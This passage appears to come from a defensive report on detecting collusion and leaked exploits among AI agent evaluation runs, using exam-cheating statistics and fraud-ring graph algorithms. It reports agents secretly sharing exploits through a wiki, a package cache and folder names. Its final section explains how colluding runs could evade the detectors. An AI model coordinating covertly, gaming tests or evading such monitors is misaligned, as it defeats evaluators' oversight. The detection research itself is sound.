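A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of innocent pairs among those flagged. The usual method, due to Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the m probabilities from smallest to largest. It then finds the largest i for which

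P_i ≤ (i/m) × q

and flags the first i pairs, where q is the acceptable share of false flags. The more pairs stand out, the lower the bar becomes for the rest. The table shows roughly what to expect if 100 of the 499,500 pairs had copied in the way described above.

| Rule | Matches needed | Copying pairs flagged | Innocent pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 15 | 90 | 115 |
| False discovery rate of 5% | 18 | 58 | 1 |
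| Bonferroni at 5% | 20 | 29 | 0.02 |

Without a correction for multiple comparisons, most flagged pairs did not copy. Controlling the false discovery rate finds twice as many copying pairs as the Bonferroni correction and adds only about one false flag. This advantage depends on how much copying there is. If only one pair had copied, it would need about 20 matches to be flagged under either rule.

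Romero and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg method on the Colombian exams, although they call it a Bonferroni correction. They note that its guarantee requires comparisons between innocent people to be independent. Comparisons among runs are not fully independent, because each run belongs to 999 pairs, and a run that chooses common exploits will match many others. The evaluator can check the procedure by applying it to isolated runs, ideally ones that were not used to estimate the p_i, and counting how many pairs it flags.

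Testing fewer pairs also raises the power. If we know from logs that each run could have reached only four others, there are 2,000 pairs to test, the Bonferroni threshold falls from 20 matches to 17, and the power rises from 29% to 71%. Setting more tasks raises the power further. With 60 impossible tasks instead of 30, and all 499,500 pairs tested, the Bonferroni threshold is 31 matches, and the test would catch the same rate of copying, half the time, in more than 90% of cases.

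The evaluator has to choose the pairs without looking at what the test will measure. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes breaking this rule with the edits from the German wiki. He tested whether edits made to the same page at nearly the same time came from different agents more often than chance would predict, but his program had already discarded every pair of edits by the same agent. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs therefore came from different agents, and the test reported a highly significant but meaningless result. After he fixed this, edits close together in time came from the same agent more often than chance would predict. The agents had certainly been sharing answers on the wiki, so the corrected result mainly shows that editing the same page at the same time was a poor measure of sharing.

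### Related tests on AI systems

The closest equivalent of a K-index for language models is in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), which tests whether GPT-4.1 and Claude models choose the same wrong answers more often than chance. Models tend to favour certain answer positions, such as option B, so the study shuffles each model's wrong answers among the questions rather than assuming that every wrong option is equally likely. This keeps the model's preferences but breaks any link to particular questions. The results suggest that models from different companies share some confident errors, but the sample had only 46 questions and not every comparison was significant. The same method would work for exploits if the evaluator shuffled them only among similar tasks. Otherwise, a task that leads every run to the same exploit would look like evidence of contact between runs.

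*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) describes a method for detecting students who copy answers from an AI assistant without reading them. A teacher chooses questions on which the assistants give characteristic answers and estimates how often genuine students would give the same ones. With these estimates, the method catches at least 95% of simulated copying and flags fewer than 8 in 10,000 genuine students. When the researchers replaced the estimates with a cautious 50% for every question, the upper bound on false flags rose to about 200 in 10,000. If 1% of students copy, the probability that a flagged student copied is at least 93% with the estimates, but the lower bound falls to 32% with the cautious values. An evaluator who lacks an isolated baseline and guesses the p_i cautiously would get a similarly weaker guarantee.

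Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, come closest to applying these ideas to colluding agents, and cite Wollack's 1997 paper as related work. They compare the agents' internal activity instead of their answers, using a tool that translates this activity into a list of words the model is disposed to say at that point. For each pair of agents, the tool measures how much more strongly the two share certain words with each other than with the rest of the group. The other agents serve as the null model, so no separate baseline is needed.

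They tested this method on groups of four agents, two of which had secret instructions to collude. When all the agents had similar roles, a group with colluders scored higher than an honest group 92% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 78% after one round of conversation and rose as the agents spoke more, much as an answer-copying test becomes more powerful when an exam has more questions. When the agents had different roles, such as a developer and three reviewers, the figure was 52%. Honest agents with similar roles share words that the others don't use, and the method incorrectly flags this as collusion. It also needs access to the model's internal activity and assumes that most of the group is innocent. In a batch where hundreds of runs have read the same message board, the remaining runs would no longer be a fair comparison.

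## Detecting that test content or an exploit has leaked to a group

Comparing runs in pairs works poorly when many of them draw on the same source. In the example with 30 impossible tasks, suppose that 300 of the 1,000 runs read the same note, which explains one exploit for one task, and that isolated runs choose that exploit 10% of the time. Two runs that follow the note will match on 6.8 tasks on average instead of 6, a difference too small to notice. But the share of runs using the exploit on that task rises from 10% to 37%, and with 1,000 runs, chance would rarely move it by more than two or three percentage points.

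Exam organisations face the same situation when somebody posts questions online, or when a teacher changes wrong answers on a whole class's answer sheets. They look for the effects on particular questions, answering times and classrooms. Nobody appears to have tested these methods on agents that share exploits, so applying them to agent runs is a proposal.

### Exposed and secure questions

Item preknowledge means that a candidate has seen an exam question (an "item") before the exam. If examiners know which questions leaked, they can compare a candidate's performance on those with performance on questions that stayed secure. Sinharay (2017), in *Detection of Item Preknowledge Using Likelihood Ratio Test and Score Test*, proposed two statistics for catching such candidates. A likelihood-ratio test fits the answers twice, once with a single ability θ for the whole exam and once with separate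 abilities θ_E for the exposed questions and θ_S for the secure ones:

L = 2 × [log P(answers | θ_E, θ_S) − log P(answers | θ)]

Under the null model, where one ability explains both sets of answers, the square root of L roughly follows a standard normal distribution once it is given a minus sign for candidates who did worse on the exposed questions. According to *Which Statistic Should Be Used to Detect Item Preknowledge*, this known null distribution is the test's advantage over an earlier statistic that had outperformed seven others on average.

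Ranger, Schmidt and Wolgast (2020), in *The Detection of Cheating on E-Exams in Higher Education*, measured how seeing questions in advance affected students' scores in a lecture hall. One day before a 20-question mock exam, they gave 39 students eight of the questions with the answers. These students got 93% of the leaked questions right in one year and 97% in the next, compared with about half for honest students. They did no better than the honest students on the 12 new questions.

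A leak is much easier to detect in a group than in one of its members. If an average honest student has an even chance on each of the eight leaked questions, about one in 256 will get them all right, or two or three of the 667 honest students in the experiment, so a perfect score is weak evidence against any one student. But the 22 informed students in the first year gave 176 answers to leaked questions, and 93% of them were correct, which is almost 12 standard deviations above the honest rate.

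Flagging individuals is also less reliable when cheating is rare, as described earlier, because many of those flagged can be innocent. *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* cites a method that caught 80% of candidates with preknowledge and wrongly flagged 3% of the others, on a 28-question test with 15 leaked questions. If 5% of candidates had preknowledge, about four in ten of those flagged would be innocent.

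The comparison also depends on a correct list of leaked questions, which examiners often lack. *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection* (2019) describes a model for detecting unusual candidates and unusual questions at the same time, without a list of either. Evaluators of agents usually lack these lists too, since the first sign of a leak may be the agents' behavior during the runs.

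### Questions that suddenly become easier

Examiners who reuse questions can watch each one over time. Liu, Han and Li (2019), in *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, model the share of candidates who get a question wrong on day t as

π_t = π₀ × (1 − exp(−exp(α + βt)))

Here π₀ is the share of wrong answers before any leak, α sets when the curve starts to fall, and β sets how fast it falls. The null model is a flat line (β = 0), and the method flags the question if β is significantly below zero. This works for adaptive exams because the computer picks questions to suit each candidate's ability, which keeps this share roughly constant until a question leaks.

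In simulations with 500 candidates a day, Liu and colleagues detected about 99% of questions that leaked quickly at the start of the month, with false positive rates of 4–8%. They detected only 68% of questions that leaked slowly and at random times within the month. Slow leaks at the start of the month took an average of 17 days to detect, by which time more than half of the candidates would have known the answer.

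Liu and colleagues also applied the method to about ten days of data from a real exam, where it flagged 32 of 2,905 questions. They take this as a sign that the exam was fairly secure. But a test with a 5% false positive rate should flag about 145 questions even if none leaked, so the method probably flagged too few questions over such a short period, and the 32 flags may all be false alarms. An older method, which compares a moving window of recent answers with earlier ones, flagged over 600, but its false positive rate in the simulations was above 70% instead of the intended 5%. Easy questions caused most of the new method's false alarms.

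A question can also seem easier because stronger candidates are taking the exam. Chen, Lee and Li (2020) therefore warn against monitoring the raw percentage of right answers in *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing*, and adjust for ability instead. With agents, a change in the mix of models can similarly be mistaken for a leak. If one model uses an exploit in 10% of runs and another in 50%, and the second model's share of the runs grows from 20% to 80%, the overall rate rises from 18% to 42% without any leak.

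Chen and colleagues also suggest a way to decide how many questions to flag. They calculate the probability that each question has already changed, then flag as few as possible while keeping the expected share of changed questions among the rest below a limit. Suppose that five questions have probabilities of 0.1%, 0.4%, 1%, 5% and 90%, and the limit is 1%. The first three average 0.5%, but adding the fourth would raise this to 1.6%, so the examiner reviews the last two. Unlike the corrections for multiple testing described earlier, which limit false accusations, this rule limits the expected share of leaked questions among those left in use, so it would suit an evaluator who mainly wants to know which tasks are still safe.

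### Answers that come too quickly

Someone who already knows the answer can respond faster. In the second year of Ranger and colleagues' study, informed students spent 12 seconds on each leaked question, while honest students spent 31. To detect this, an examiner can take the logarithm of each response time, then subtract the average for that question and then the average for that student. The remainder shows how unusually fast or slow the student was on that question. The examiner divides each remainder by the standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up for each student. If log times are roughly normal, as the null model assumes, an honest student's total should be close to the number of questions.

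Qian, Staniewska and colleagues (2016) estimated normal response times from candidates who took an exam early in its use, then compared later candidates against them (*Using Response Time to Detect Item Preknowledge in Computer-Based Licensure Examinations*). On one exam, they found two of 111 questions that might have leaked and two of 1,172 candidates who showed signs of preknowledge. On a second, adaptive exam, they found none. Statistics that combine response times with answers may detect a leak even when few test takers have benefited from it. *A Statistical Test for the Detection of Item Compromise* (2023) reports that about 20 test takers with preknowledge were enough for easier questions that distinguish less well between strong and weak candidates.

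Cheating does not always save time, however. Ranger and colleagues also had 12 students leave the room during the exam and come back with a note listing all the answers. These students got 95% right but took longer than honest students, 39 seconds per question compared with 33, probably because they went back to change earlier answers. They changed 6.6 answers each on average, compared with 0.8 for honest students. When the researchers combined 18 indicators in a classification tree, the number of changes was the most useful indicator, but the tree caught only 42% of the cheaters, with a false positive rate of 1%.

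### Erasures and tampered classrooms

Changed answers are also the main evidence when teachers tamper with answer sheets, because optical scanners can pick up the faint marks of an erased answer. Wollack, Cohen and Eckerly's Erasure Detection Index, as Qin (2016), in *Multilevel Detection of Possible Test Tampering Through Erasure Analysis*, sets it out, is

EDI = (X − ΣP_i − 0.5) / √(ΣP_i(1 − P_i))

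X is the number of erased questions that the student ended up getting right, P_i is the probability of this student getting question i right, and the 0.5 corrects for using a smooth curve to approximate whole numbers. The examiner estimates the student's ability only from the questions without erasures, because nobody has tampered with those. If a student erased five answers, had a 40% chance on each, and ended up with all five right, the index is (5 − 2 − 0.5)/1.1, or about 2.3. Under the null model, the index follows a standard normal distribution, so about one honest student in 90 would score this high.

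The index's developers tested it on 250,000 simulated students. With the false positive rate set at 0.1% or 0.5%, it generally detected more than 90% of tampering among students in the bottom three fifths for ability, but only 68% when the tamperer had changed five answers. It wrongly flagged too many of the weakest students, especially those who had guessed the last few answers and later revised them.

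Harmless erasures can hide tampering. Qin describes a student who made 22 erasures, eight from wrong to right and 13 from one wrong answer to another. The student's index was an unremarkable 0.48. Counting only the eight wrong-to-right erasures raised it to 3.78. But those eight answers are all right by definition, so the modified index will be high for honest students too, and an examiner cannot judge it against the usual normal curve.

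Later versions of the index apply to whole classes or schools. Sinharay (2017), in *Detecting Fraudulent Erasures at an Aggregate Level*, modified an existing group index that flagged slightly too few groups, and increased its power. Peng and Sinharay (2021) reported a further gain in simulations from an estimate that pulls each group's average towards the overall average, and pulls small groups further because their averages are less reliable. In Qin's version, the weight on a school's own average is

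a = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

where τ² is the variance between schools, σ² the variance between students and n the number of students. If τ² is 0.04 and σ² is 1, a school with 25 students gets a weight of 0.5 and one with 100 students gets 0.8. The same adjustment would help an evaluator who compares groups of runs of very different sizes, such as all the runs that used the same server.

In *To Catch a Cheat*, published in Education Next, Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt describe how they looked for tampering in Chicago without using erasures. They searched for classrooms whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose students gave suspicious patterns of answers, such as the same answers to a block of consecutive questions. These two signs are nearly unrelated in honest classrooms, so Jacob and Levitt could predict how many classrooms would show both by chance. They attributed the excess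 to cheating, and estimated that it occurred in 3.4–5.6% of classrooms. The method is weaker at detecting subtle tampering. Qin reports that its power in simulations was at most about 60%, when a teacher changed the same six consecutive answers for half the class, and lower when the teacher changed fewer answers or picked them at random.

The Chicago schools then retested more than 100 classrooms under secure conditions. The suspected classrooms lost all their excess gains, while classrooms with large gains but normal answers largely kept theirs. An evaluator can do the same by re-running the suspicious tasks in clean, isolated environments. If the exploit rate falls back, something in the original setting caused the rise, though the cause could be a file left there by mistake rather than contact between runs.

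### Original tasks and fresh variants

An evaluator can create secure questions by writing variants of the original tasks that need the same skill but have new answers. In a lookup task, for example, the variant could ask about a different town. Runs that depend on leaked answers should do worse on the variants. Suppose that 70 of 100 runs pass on the originals and 45 of 100 pass on the variants. If p is the overall pass rate, here 0.575, then

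z = (0.70 − 0.45) / √(p(1 − p)(1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.25 / 0.070 ≈ 3.6

If originals and variants were equally easy and all 200 runs were independent, a gap at least this large in the expected direction would occur about once in 6,000 evaluations.

The runs may not be independent, because some tasks are much harder than others. If each set of 100 consists of ten tasks with ten runs each, and runs on the same task are correlated at 0.3, the design effect described earlier is 3.7 and z falls to about 1.9. The evaluator can recover much of the lost statistical power by comparing each variant with its original, since a hard task will usually have a hard variant.

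Variants with new answers don't reveal a leaked exploit that works whatever the answer is. The configuration file that marks every test as passed would work equally well on the variants, so z would be close to zero even if every run used it. To detect that such an exploit has leaked, the evaluator has to check how often runs use it and whether that changes over time.

The wrong answers to variants can be more informative than the pass rate. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the question is what the ball costs. *Upon Repeated Reflection* tested experienced survey participants on a version that asked about the bat instead, and found that those who gave an answer about the ball were much faster than those who answered the question about the bat. The faster participants appear to have repeated an answer from memory. Similarly,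 a run that submits the original task's answer to a variant must have got that answer from somewhere, though the source could be its training data and not another run.

### When the exploit rate changed

The simplest test for a spreading exploit compares its rate on the same task in the two halves of the evaluation, with the formula for z above. A change-point model can also estimate when the rise began. It assumes one exploit rate before the change and another after it, and tries every possible time for the change. For each time it calculates

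ℓ = x₁ ln p₁ + (n₁ − x₁) ln(1 − p₁) + x₂ ln p₂ + (n₂ − x₂) ln(1 − p₂)

where n₁ runs finished before the change and x₁ of them used the exploit, p₁ is x₁/n₁, and the terms with a 2 refer to the runs after it. The best estimate is the time with the highest ℓ.

Suppose 20 runs finish every hour for ten hours, and the numbers using the exploit are 2, 1, 3, 2, 2, 7, 8, 9, 7 and 8. The best split is after the fifth hour, when the rate rises from 10% to 39%. Twice the difference between ℓ for this split and ℓ for a constant rate is 23.9. For a change time chosen in advance, a value that large would arise by chance about once in a million. Because the evaluator searched nine possible times, a safer test is to shuffle the runs between hours several thousand times and count how often the best split in the shuffled data gives a value at least as large. The estimated time is fairly precise, because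 moving the split one hour earlier or later makes the data at least 30 times less probable.

If the exploit spreads gradually, the model will usually place the change in the middle of the rise, after the first contact. The evaluator should therefore search the logs from well before that point, including for the bursts of access to shared resources discussed in the next section. Liu and colleagues' curve describes a gradual rise better, with π_t as the share of runs that do not use the exploit. It assumes that everyone eventually learns the secret, but most of the DeepMind agents never noticed the cheating. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a minimum value for π_t, which an evaluator would probably need.

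Early runs are a good baseline only if they predate the leak. In a simulation Qin reports, a method that looked for unusual growth in scores across three tests caught every group that cheated at the third and 71% of those that cheated at the second, but only 7% of those that cheated at the first. If the exploit was already on a shared server when the evaluation began, early and late runs could look the same.

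### Steps and tokens in place of response time

Steps (the number of actions a run takes) and tokens (the pieces of text the model reads and writes) reflect how much work an agent did better than time does, because time also depends on how busy the machines are. The evaluator can take the logarithm of either count and compare a run that passed with isolated runs that passed the same task. If isolated runs typically need 60 steps and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5, a run that passes in 12 steps is 3.2 standard deviations below the average. Failed runs don't belong in this comparison, because the agent may have given up early in some of them.

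Agents in contact may use more steps rather than fewer, like the students who came back with a note, because reading messages and helping other agents also take steps. The number of steps between a run's first sign of the exploit and its submission may show the effect better than the total. A count of the runs that abandoned an honest attempt and then used the exploit might also show it better, and would be the closest equivalent of a count of wrong-to-right erasures. A count of all changes would be of little use because agents revise their work all the time.

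### Ruling out other causes

A gap between originals and variants, or between early and late runs, can have causes other than contact between agents. To tell these causes apart, the evaluator can keep some runs isolated throughout the evaluation and give both isolated and connected runs a mix of originals and variants. The table shows the results expected from each cause alone.

| Cause | Isolated runs | Connected runs |
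|---|---|---|
| Variants are harder | lower pass rate on variants throughout | the same |
| Solutions in training data | lower pass rate on variants throughout | the same |
| Software changed partway | pass or exploit rate changes at that time | the same |
| Answers leaked between runs | no change | pass rate rises on originals only |
| Exploit leaked between runs | no change | exploit rate rises wherever the exploit works |

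Suppose the connected runs in the example pass 70% of originals and 45% of variants, and that 100 isolated runs on each set pass 55% and 45%. The isolated runs show a gap of 10 percentage points without any contact, which leaves 15 points of the connected runs' 25-point gap unexplained. The standard error of this 15-point difference is 9.8 points, so z is only 1.5. The evaluator would need about 380 runs in each of the four groups to get a z of 3 from the same percentages.

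Agents may do worse on variants of a task because the variants are harder or because they memorised the original solutions, and the isolated runs cannot show which. Testing a model that finished training before the original tasks were published can help, because it cannot have memorised their solutions. If it also does worse on the variants, they are probably harder. If agents can search the web, a run may also find a published solution without contact with any other run. The isolated runs therefore need the same web access as the connected ones, or evaluators will mistake a successful search for a leak.

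A software change can cause a rise in cheating that is especially easy to mistake for a leak. If an update breaks the honest way to solve a task, agents in all runs may start using the exploit within the same hour, whether or not they are in contact. Isolated runs should then show the same rise. If no isolated runs were under way at the time, the evaluator can run the task in isolation on both the old and new software and compare the exploit rates.

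## Finding groups of runs with fraud-ring graph methods

An evaluator can only watch for a rising exploit rate if they know which exploit to count. If they don't yet know what spread between runs, or how, they can look for groups of runs that used the same unusual resources. Online fraud investigators have a similar problem. They search logs from millions of accounts for fraud rings, which are groups of accounts acting for the same person or business.

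### Linking accounts through what they share

Fraud rings leave shared traces partly because attackers have limited money. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) shows a week of photo uploads by 450 Facebook accounts that advertised diet pills. These accounts switched among a small set of internet addresses and uploaded many photos from each, while 450 ordinary accounts uploaded at scattered times from a much wider range of addresses. Cao and colleagues suggest that attackers can afford only a few machines, and that customers who buy likes or followers set deadlines.

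Investigators draw such data as a two-sided graph, with accounts on one side and the things they used or acted on, such as devices, internet addresses, pages or products, on the other. An edge joins an account to each thing it used, and the degree of a thing is the number of accounts joined to it. A fraud ring shows up as a block of accounts and targets with unusually many edges between them. If many of the accounts also act on the same unusual targets at nearly the same time, they show lockstep behaviour.

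For AI agents, one side of the graph would be runs, and the other could be file paths, cache entries, credentials, outside addresses or exploit categories. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes screening agents' resource use and their updates to shared memory for signs of collusion. But nobody seems to have tried the three algorithms below on logs from agent evaluations, so this use of them is a proposal.

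Lockstep behaviour is also less suspicious in agents than in people. An evaluator's software may start 500 runs at once, and all of them may install the same packages within minutes.

### CopyCatch: the same pages in the same time windows

A Facebook user can "like" a page only once, so anyone selling likes needs many accounts. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) defines a suspicious group as at least n users who all liked the same m or more pages, where the group's likes for each page fall within a window of length 2Δt. Each page has its own window, so a group that likes one page in January and another in July still counts.

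In practice the algorithm accepts users who match only a share ρ of the pages. Let σ_i be the number of the m chosen pages that user i liked inside the window. The algorithm looks for the pages and windows that maximise

score = sum of σ_i over all users with σ_i ≥ ρm

Finding the best group exactly would take too long on a large graph, so CopyCatch improves a guess step by step:

1. Start from a guess at the pages and the time of each window.
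2. Keep the pages fixed, and shift each window slightly to wherever it captures the most likes from matching users.
3. Keep the windows fixed, and replace a page if another one covers all the same users and some more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Neither step can lower the score, and the score has a ceiling, so the process must stop. It may stop at a group that scores higher than similar groups but not the highest overall. Facebook therefore used a faster version that starts from many randomly chosen likes at once. This version hasn't been proven to converge, but it settled within a few rounds on real data.

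Beutel and colleagues also calculated how much a ring could do without forming a detectable group. If it fills one page after another with as many likes as it safely can, N accounts can quickly give M pages at most

(m − 1)N + (n − 1)M − (n − 1)(m − 1)

likes. With n = 20 and m = 5, a ring of 1,000 accounts could give 100 pages 5,824 likes, out of 100,000 possible. After that, with a window of one week, most pages could gain no more than 19 likes a week from the ring. This assumes that CopyCatch finds every group that meets the definition. A cleverer ring could do better, but finding its best strategy is a version of a problem in graph theory that has been open since 1951.

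In February 2013, Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups caught by CopyCatch and found that all 22 had produced likes deceptively. This is good evidence, although with a sample of 22, as many as one in eight of the caught groups could still have been innocent. In an artificial graph with 20 planted attacks, CopyCatch flagged no innocent users and caught nearly all of the attackers when the attacks were large. In a single pass, it had trouble finding attacks that barely met the definition.

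On a run-resource graph, CopyCatch would look for, say, 20 runs that each opened the same five files within an hour of one another. It would also find the 500 runs that installed the same packages, unless the evaluator removed the installs first.

### SynchroTrap: clustering accounts by timed actions

Runs often open the same file many times, whereas CopyCatch assumes that each user acts on each target once. Cao and colleagues built SynchroTrap for repeated actions. It records every action as an account, a time and a "constraint", which is something the attacker can't easily vary, such as an internet address or the page a customer paid to promote. Two actions match if they have the same constraint and happen within a set time of each other, for example an hour. The similarity of two accounts is then

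similarity = matched actions / (actions of A + actions of B − matched actions)

If one run made 10 requests to a shared server, another made 8, and 6 requests appear in both, their similarity is 6 / (10 + 8 − 6) = 0.5. SynchroTrap links every pair of accounts whose similarity exceeds a threshold and treats each connected set as a cluster. This is fast, but one account that resembles members of two separate groups will merge them, even if the groups have nothing else in common.

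In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram involving more than two million accounts. Security staff checked random samples of these accounts and confirmed at least 99% of them in each of five applications, such as photo uploads and page likes. In the applications where Facebook had other detectors to compare with, those detectors had missed at least 70% of the accounts SynchroTrap found.

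Some of this precision comes from ignoring small clusters. Facebook's security team set a minimum of 200 accounts because nearly every account in clusters above that size proved malicious. The same minimum would have included the roughly 1,200 agents on the July 2026 message board but excluded a group of 20 runs. Facebook also cancelled an account's action only if it matched an action by every other account in the cluster. An evaluator could similarly start by re-examining the tasks on which the runs' actions matched.

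The paper's guarantee against evasion is much weaker than its results. The paper proves that fewer than C(w, ⌊w/2⌋) accounts can act on one target without detection, where w is the number of matching windows in the detection period. In its example of one-hour windows over a week, w is 168 and the limit is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts. The real limit is presumably far lower, but the proof doesn't establish it.

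### FRAUDAR: dense blocks with a discount for popular targets

Ring members can hide by also following celebrities or reviewing popular products. Hooi, Shin and colleagues (2017), in *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage*, designed FRAUDAR so that such camouflage doesn't help. It ignores time and gives any set S of accounts and targets the score

g(S) = (total weight of the edges inside S) / (number of nodes in S)

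where an edge to a target of degree d has weight 1/ln(d + 5). An investigator can also add a weight for an account that looks suspicious for other reasons.

The discount is necessary because popular targets form dense blocks by themselves. It uses a logarithm because dividing by d would let a target with one edge contribute as much as a target with thousands. The discount depends only on the target's degree, so edges from the ring to honest targets don't change the weights inside the ring's block. If the weight depended on the account's activity, a ring member could lower its score by following thousands of celebrities.

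The search starts with the whole graph and repeatedly removes the node whose edges contribute the least weight. When no nodes remain, the algorithm returns the highest-scoring set it encountered. That score is always at least half of the best possible one. In the best set, every node must contribute at least the set's average, g*, because removing a weaker node would raise the average. Just before the algorithm removes its first member of that set, that member contributes at least g* and is the weakest node left, so every remaining node contributes at least g*. Adding up these contributions counts each edge at most twice, so the average at that point is at least g*/2.

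On a 2009 Twitter graph with 1.47 billion follows, FRAUDAR found 4,031 followers and 4,313 followed accounts with 68% of all possible follows between them. Many of these accounts had advertised follower-buying services, while almost none in two comparison groups had. In a sample labelled blind by hand, 57% of the detected followers were classed as fraudulent, suspended or deleted, compared with 25% of undetected accounts with similar numbers of followers. The detected group was certainly abnormal, but the labels don't establish that every account in it belonged to a fraudster.

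### Twenty runs among 500

Suppose 500 runs all use the same 10 common packages, and 20 of them also touch the same 10 unusual paths, such as files in a temporary folder on a shared server. The table compares four sets that an algorithm could return.

| Set | Edges | Nodes | Edges / nodes | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 runs and 10 packages | 5,000 | 510 | 9.8 | 1.6 |
| 20 runs and 10 unusual paths | 200 | 30 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
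| The whole graph | 5,200 | 520 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| 20 runs, 10 paths and 10 packages | 400 | 40 | 10.0 | 2.4 |

By plain density, the packages rank above the unusual paths, with a score of 9.8 against 6.7. FRAUDAR weights each edge to a package at 1/ln(505), or 0.16, and each edge to an unusual path at 1/ln(25), or 0.31. With these weights, the unusual paths rank higher, with a score of 2.1 against 1.6 for the packages.

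FRAUDAR would return the last set in the table. This set contains the right 20 runs but also includes the packages as suspicious resources, because all 20 runs used them. Without weights, this set and the whole graph would both have a density of exactly 10, so plain density could not separate the 20 runs from the others.

Smaller groups are harder to find. If only six runs shared the ten paths, those runs and paths would score 1.56, slightly less than the whole graph's 1.59, so FRAUDAR would return the whole graph. Hooi and colleagues also prove a limit on how many edges a ring can have without detection. It doesn't help here because the limit for 20 runs and 10 paths is about 455 edges, and only 200 are possible.

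Removing the packages before the search would make the small group stand out. Murtuza had to do something similar with the German wiki, where eight general pages, including the front page, raised the number of pairs of edits to compare from 27,162 to 556,513. But when he dropped such pages from every analysis, he lost the front page, which the agents had repeatedly vandalised. He then excluded general pages only from the analyses they distorted. An evaluator could leave common resources out of the search for groups and still check them for messages.

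The 20 runs may also have touched the ten paths for an innocent reason. If they were all attempts at the same task, the task could require those files, in which case isolated runs on that task would touch them too.

### How much density proves

Algorithms that search for dense groups return a group from any graph, even a random one. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) used data on 26 information operations (covert campaigns to influence opinion on social media) to measure how misleading this can be. They built separate graphs for actions such as sharing a link or using a hashtag, and searched each for a dense group. With a null model that allowed for items going viral, the search found a group significantly denser than chance in 184 of 199 cases. Only 84 of these groups contained clearly more known members of the operation than a random group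 of the same size would. Many of the others consisted mostly of ordinary accounts.

They also worked out how strong the signal must be before anyone can detect a group. For each pair of accounts, let p be the chance that an innocent pair would act at least as closely in time. The score −ln p − 1 then averages 0 for innocent pairs and some higher value μ for coordinating ones. For k coordinating accounts among n, no test is reliable if

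μ < the smaller of √(2 ln(n/k)/(k − 1)) and √2 n/k²

and fast tests succeed if

μ > the smaller of √n/(k − 1) and √(2n(n − 1))/(k(k − 1))

Between the two limits, detection may take an impractical amount of computing.

For 20 runs among 500, the limits are about 0.58 and 1.18. A μ of 1.18 corresponds to a typical p of 0.11, so the group can be detectable even when no single pair looks suspicious. For five runs among 500, the upper limit is 5.6, or a typical p of about 0.001. The formulas are approximations for large populations and assume that pairs are independent, so they are only rough for 500 runs.

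The result also depends on what the null model treats as normal. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) compares the similarity between accounts with what would be expected if the same items were shuffled among them, keeping each account's activity and each item's popularity fixed. In data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts had the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74. Chance would produce a similarity that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but over 90% of the time for the more active pair. Two runs with large budgets would probably also look alike by chance, because each touches so many files.

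Silva and colleagues' best method ranked a random member of an operation above a random ordinary account 75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored nearly 100% on one Venezuelan operation but 34% on an Iranian one. The test excluded about half of the operations' accounts because they had shared too few items to compare.

A null model can also hide real coordination. One that Iannucci and colleagues tried redraws the time of each action from the times at which any account used the same item. If only two accounts ever used an item, once each, p is always 1. The test would therefore never flag a file that one run wrote and one other run read, although that file could be what the evaluator is looking for.

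### Newer methods

*Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) describes graphs that keep each type of action as a separate layer. An evaluator could similarly use separate layers for files, credentials and outside addresses. In theory, M equally informative layers lower the signal needed in each by a factor of √M. Iannucci and colleagues found a smaller benefit in practice, because most pairs of accounts had only one or two of the seven types of action in common. Identifying an operation's members was also harder with the layers combined than with the best single layer for that operation.

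*Dupin* (2025) presents a faster search for dense groups, developed with Grab, a payments and food delivery company in Southeast Asia. It is meant to search graphs with billions of connections within seconds. Even a large agent evaluation is small by comparison, so speed is unlikely to be the main difficulty.

Other recent detectors use graph neural networks. These describe each account by repeatedly combining its features with those of its neighbours, and learn from labelled examples which descriptions indicate fraud. They can detect patterns that nobody has written a formula for, but they need many labelled examples, and a ring can make its accounts harder to distinguish by linking them to honest ones. Evaluators know of only a few cases of coordinated agents, so methods that need no labels are more practical for now.

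### A cache used as a message board

A package cache normally has a simple pattern. Runs download files that come from outside, and the files a run needs depend on its task. If runs use the cache as a message board, as the agents did with Artifactory in 2026, the graph should show several differences:

- Runs upload files, and other runs read them soon afterwards.
- Runs on unrelated tasks open the same files, which no task requires.
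- The same runs return to one folder again and again to check for new entries.

The evaluator has to decide what counts as one resource. If the whole board is a single node that 1,200 runs use, its weighted score is 0.14, far below that of the common packages in the example. If the board appears as 2,000 separate messages, each opened by 100 of the runs, the score is 13.4. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) gives a comparable example from Weibo, a Chinese social network, where a campaign used three million fake accounts to follow only 20 customers. The group's edge density was close to that of legitimate users.

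Logs of opened files may miss messages that agents put in folder names, as some did in July 2026, because other agents can read these by listing the parent folder without opening anything. The graph therefore needs edges for listings too, although a routine program that lists every folder will add many edges that don't reflect coordination.

It would also help to link one run directly to another whenever the second read something the first wrote. Runs that only download packages should have no such links. But some caches store a package when a run first requests it, and the log may show that run as the author. The evaluator has to separate these automatic copies from deliberate uploads.

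### Evasion and missing logs

FRAUDAR can withstand camouflage but is vulnerable to groups that spread out their activity. Suppose each pair among 20 runs exchanges messages through its own file. Each of the 190 files then has a degree of only 2, and the block scores 0.93, below the common packages. The direct links would still expose this group, because every run has a link to or from each of the other 19. Agents could also slow down so that their actions rarely fall within the same time window, which would defeat CopyCatch and SynchroTrap but not FRAUDAR.

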